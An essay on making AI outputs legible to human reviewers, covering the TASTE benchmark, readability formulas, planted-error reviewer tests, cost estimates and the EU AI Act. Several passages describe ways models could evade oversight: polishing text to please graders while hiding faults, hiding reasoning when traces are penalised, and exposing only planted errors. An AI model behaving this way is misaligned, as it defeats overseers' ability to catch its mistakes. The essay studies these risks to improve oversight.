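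Lean can check a proof automatically, but people still have to read the statement being proved to make sure it is the intended one. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using AI agents to write a Lean proof about a cryptographic protocol. Most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. For a full protocol, this review can mean auditing a thousand lines. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a public collection of AI-formalized mathematics, warns that people still need to check that the formal statements match the originals. Rute (2025) recommends "challenge files", which fix a theorem's statement before anyone tries to prove it. People would then have to read each statement only once, though he notes that the agreed statement could be wrong.

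A readability rule for machine-checked work should cover the statement, the definitions and the axioms. The proof needs to be readable only if someone wants to learn from it.

### AI critics

Most of what reviewers read has no formal statement that a program could check. For example, no theorem settles whether a plan for safety research is good. An AI critic might take over that kind of judgement, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models do it.

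Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals in response to questions about AI safety. For each question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, the scores differed by at least two points out of five, and the researchers said they were strongly confident. A model has to pick the proposal that the researchers preferred.

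Claude Fable 5 did best, scoring 60%, while guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although they were among the best models at other work. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time, and they think future models could close the gap.

The test is small, and each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs when the two proposals answered different questions, so part of its difficulty may lie in comparing answers to the same question. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model had done little reasoning and could not search the web. Because the test counts every disagreement with the researchers as a mistake, it can't identify a model whose judgement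 is better than theirs.

Even so, nobody could responsibly leave such decisions to an AI critic that does little better than chance. AI critics are more useful where they can identify a specific problem, such as a skipped test, that a person can confirm. Human judgement still matters, but in a shrinking part of the work. People mostly need to read the statement being proved, the problems a critic has flagged, and whatever nobody knows how to check automatically.

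### Difficulty and missed errors

There is good evidence that reading difficulty harms comprehension. Both lawyers and laypeople understood and remembered less of a contract when it was written in legalese. *TASTE* reports an example from oversight, in which researchers discussed why they had scored a proposal differently and sometimes found that one of them had misread it, even though they were experts reading carefully in their own field. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions and 68% for the revised scores in which they were strongly confident, though misreading was just one of several causes of disagreement.

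There is less direct evidence that difficulty makes reviewers miss errors. In the experiments where reviewers missed more errors, the harder-to-read maths solutions were also longer, and the harder-to-read programs were also better at passing simple tests, so readability may not have been the cause. A cleaner experiment would put the same error into plain and convoluted versions of the same output and count how many reviewers find it in each. Until someone does this, any estimate of how much a readability rule would help is a guess.

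### Which way outputs drift

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows how hard an output can be to read when its author was under no pressure to explain itself. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her complaints that the paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied and that many of the citations were irrelevant. She asked GPT-6 Astra what the central construction was supposed to achieve, and it had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer. After studying the proof with several colleagues for about three weeks, she could give talks explaining it to other specialists.

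Moshkovitz had no trouble with the mathematics itself, so the paper is decent evidence that a model can be excellent at solving a problem and poor at explaining the solution. Nobody compared it with a paper by an earlier model, so it isn't evidence of drift. However, training that rewarded only correct answers made solutions less intelligible over time, and some reasoning traces already contain passages that nobody can follow.

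Outputs seem to become more polished where somebody rewards presentation. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals by six language models with papers that scientists published later. Expert reviewers, who did not know which were which, found that the models' proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in their chances of success. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's account of GPT-6.2 Astra, describes the model as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

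Developers also have commercial reasons to make outputs readable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said when the model came out that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritize this. Customers who struggle with a model's answers can switch to another model. This gives developers a reason to improve the text customers see, but little reason to improve internal reports, long logs or code that only another agent reads.

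It is therefore plausible that outputs will become harder to read when nobody rewards their wording, but not that all outputs will. When wording is rewarded, the more likely danger is text that reads well but hides its faults, and a rule requiring readable wording would not prevent that.

### Readability formulas

Whether a rule can work depends mostly on what it measures. The easiest option is a readability formula. One of the best known, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

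grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Suppose a model writes this summary for a nurse:

*The clinic raised the dose by twenty percent in March and cut it by twenty percent in April, so the dose is back where it began. The nurse can use the old chart, since it lists the right number of drops for that dose.*

The summary has 44 words, 52 syllables and two sentences, which gives a grade of 6.9. It is also wrong. A rise of 20% followed by a cut of 20% leaves the dose 4% lower than it was. The model can improve its score by splitting the sentences:

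*The clinic raised the dose by twenty percent in March. It cut the dose by twenty percent in April. The dose is back where it began. The nurse can use the old chart. It lists the right number of drops for that dose.*

The grade falls to 1.8, a level that a child of seven or eight should be able to read, but the error is still there and may be harder to find. In the first version, the word "so" before the false claim shows that it is a conclusion drawn from the numbers before it, while in the second version it looks like one more fact.

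The score would get worse if the model added a sentence that exposed the error, such as "A dose of fifty drops would have risen to sixty and then fallen to forty-eight."

| Version | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | 22.0 | 1.18 | 6.9 |
| Five sentences | 8.6 | 1.19 | 1.8 |
| Five sentences and the example | 9.7 | 1.24 | 2.8 |

A developer who rewarded low grades would be training the model to leave such examples out.

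Readability formulas are also mediocre measures of reading difficulty. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 traditional measures with six based on language models, using five collections of English texts that people had rated or written for different levels. It ranked the measures by how well each agreed with the human ratings. The three methods that prompted a language model for a rating had the best average ranks, between 2.4 and 3.2. The best traditional measure, a count of difficult words, averaged 8.6, and Flesch-Kincaid came around 12th.

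People who rated 90 explanations by GPT-4 most often gave vocabulary as the reason for their ratings, but they also mentioned the topic, the depth of detail and the use of examples or analogies, none of which a formula can detect.

Whether a language model can judge readability depends on what "readable" means. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) tested readability measures against the eye movements of 638 adults instead of ratings. The participants read newspaper articles in which each paragraph was either the original or a simpler version written by a language teacher. Comparing two versions of the same paragraph kept the topic constant, so any difference in reading came from the writing. A good measure should predict how much easier the simpler version was to read.

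None of the 20 readability measures, which included formulas, commercial systems and ratings from leading language models, predicted reading difficulty well. Surprisal was usually the best predictor, and word length and frequency also did better than the readability measures. This held for native speakers and for people who learned English later, and for both paragraphs and single sentences.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because language models are fairly good at predicting which texts people call difficult but poor at predicting how smoothly people read them. Simplification also had only a small effect on reading, saving native speakers about 12 milliseconds per word, or roughly 12 seconds per thousand words they looked at, and other readers 32 milliseconds per word. Neither study planted errors in the texts, so neither can show whether a better score would help a reviewer.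 It may still be useful to have a person look at outputs that score low, but a high score is a poor reason to accept an output.

### A test with planted errors

A better standard would measure legibility directly. The developer takes a sample of outputs of one kind, such as code changes or incident reports, and puts errors into some of them. Reviewers with the usual training judge each output in a fixed time, such as ten minutes, without knowing which ones contain errors. That kind of output passes if reviewers catch enough of the errors, perhaps at least 70%, without rejecting too many sound outputs, perhaps at most 10%. Splitting long sentences would improve the result only if it helped reviewers notice errors.

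The test applies to a kind of output and a kind of reviewer, and can't certify any single document. It is also slow. If the false acceptance rate is around 30%, the developer needs about 323 independent judgements of faulty outputs to estimate it to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Reviewing these and an equal number of sound outputs takes about 108 hours at ten minutes each.

A test in which half of the outputs are wrong will probably overstate how well reviewers find errors, since people are better at finding errors that occur often. But if only 5% of the outputs contain errors, the developer needs 6,460 outputs to get 323 faulty ones, and the reviewing time rises to nearly 1,080 hours. A less time-consuming way to keep errors rare is to plant a few in reviewers' ordinary work, as airport security does with images of fake weapons. The developer must then ensure that every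 planted error is removed before anyone uses the output.

Planted errors can also be unrepresentative of real ones. Weak AI monitors were much better at finding planted mistakes than genuine ones in one model's traces, and the same could be true of people. A good test would include real errors that earlier reviews had missed and errors that another model had written to be convincing. The test should also change regularly, because if developers train a model against a fixed set of errors, it may learn to make those easy to see while its other mistakes stay hidden.

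This standard takes more work to apply than a formula and is less tidy, but it measures what a reviewer is there to do. Kirchner and colleagues have run a similar test using the model's own mistakes and a 45-second limit, so it is feasible for short outputs. It is unclear whether it would work for a change to thousands of lines of code.

### What a rule might cost

Suppose that reviewers look at 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. If they approve 48% of the wrong outputs, they miss 24 errors. If they approve 30%, they miss 15. A rule that lowered the rate from 48% to 30% would therefore stop nine more errors. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, reviewers accepted roughly 30% of wrong programs before the model was trained and 48% after.

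The rule would also require some outputs to be revised. If one output in ten failed the standard, someone would have to revise 100 outputs, about 95 of which were already correct. That is about 11 revisions for each extra error stopped. At half an hour of staff time per revision, the work would take 50 hours, or more than five and a half hours per error. That much work makes sense only where an approved error could do serious harm. If the model can do the rewriting itself, most of the added time would go to a person checking the new versions. Clearer outputs might also save time. Saving one minute per output would save nearly 17 hours over the whole batch.

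This example probably overstates the benefit, because the programs before and after training differed in more than readability. If a rule lowered the false acceptance rate only from 48% to 43%, it would prevent two or three errors instead of nine, and preventing each one would take about 40 revisions.

A rule can also make the model itself less accurate, which is the legibility tax. Even a small loss matters when most outputs are right:

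| | No rule | Rule, same accuracy | Rule, lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 48% | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 24 | 15 | 24 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 26 | 35 | 56 |

Even on the generous assumption, the rule's benefit disappears if the share of wrong outputs rises from 5% to 8%. Reviewers then approve as many errors as they would without the rule, and have more than twice as many rejected outputs to deal with. If accuracy fell by 20 points, as it did when Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to be checkable, a quarter of the outputs would be wrong and reviewers would approve 75 errors. Rules that require retraining the model to solve and explain a problem in the same text are therefore hard to justify unless the loss of accuracy has become much smaller since 2024.

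### Where the rule could apply

The cost depends on where in the process the developer puts the rule.

| Place | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The developer asks the model for clear, short outputs | The model may not follow them |
| Reward | Training favours outputs that meet the standard | The model may learn to satisfy the measure without helping anyone |
| Acceptance gate | Outputs that fail the standard go back or get extra review | Reviewers may let outputs through when they need the work |
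| Reading budget | Reviewers read only a set amount for each task | The model may leave out something important |
| Separate translation | The model writes a second version for reviewers and keeps the original | The two versions may not match |

Instructing a model to write readably takes little effort, so a developer might as well start there. Rewarding readability changes a model's habits more reliably, but it also makes the model most likely to exploit flaws in how readability is measured. Developers should not apply these rewards to the reasoning trace, where penalties can teach a model to stop mentioning what it does.

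Jerry and colleagues designed a gate for a system that turns medical notes into medication instructions for patients, including people with cognitive disabilities. Software scores each text for readability and compares it with the source. If the score is too low for the intended reader, or if the instructions contradict the recorded dose or omit a warning, a person must review the text before release. Other texts can go out without individual review, while supervisors watch for changes such as a rise in alerts. Combining a readability score with checks on the facts is sensible, because the score alone would have approved the summary about the dose. However, the design has not been tested with users, so it isn't known whether its thresholds catch the texts that patients misunderstand. If the developer later trains the model on which outputs passed, the gate also becomes a reward signal.

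A reading budget, such as half an hour or about 7,000 words per task, limits how much text a reviewer has to read. The limit has to apply to the whole task, since a model could otherwise split a long report into many short ones. A budget can also limit the number of steps in an argument, which gives some protection against obfuscated arguments. But a model that shortens a report to fit the budget may omit a detail the reviewer needed.

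Mathematicians have been trying out a human version of separate translation. Aaronson contrasts how OpenAI and Anthropic have released their results. OpenAI published its October proofs as they were and left other people to make sense of them. When an Anthropic model found the key idea for faster solutions to two classic computing problems, the company paid two experts, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, to write a readable account before the result came out. He sees drawbacks in both approaches, because OpenAI's leaves people competing to do thankless work and Anthropic's lets a company choose who explains the discovery.

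Experts translate too slowly for everyday oversight, so a model would usually have to do it. The reviewer, like a reader of Lean code, must then judge whether the readable version has the same meaning as the original. Software can confirm that quotations and numbers match, and reviewers can compare a few passages in detail. For anything with serious consequences, requiring a translation that passes a check before the output is used seems best. This leaves the solution and the reasoning trace unchanged, so it should have little effect on accuracy, and its failures are visible, unlike those of a reward for readability. For low-stakes outputs, instructions and a reading budget are probably enough.

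### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already has a similar requirement for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 13 requires companies to design these systems so that the organizations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply clear instructions that those organizations can understand. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it.

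Neither article sets a readability score, a reading time or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. Jerry and colleagues find that the Act gives little guidance on how to build effective oversight into a system. A company could show clear wording and a stop button without knowing whether its reviewers notice mistakes. A test with planted errors would provide much better evidence that reviewers can interpret the output correctly, but the Act does not specifically require one.
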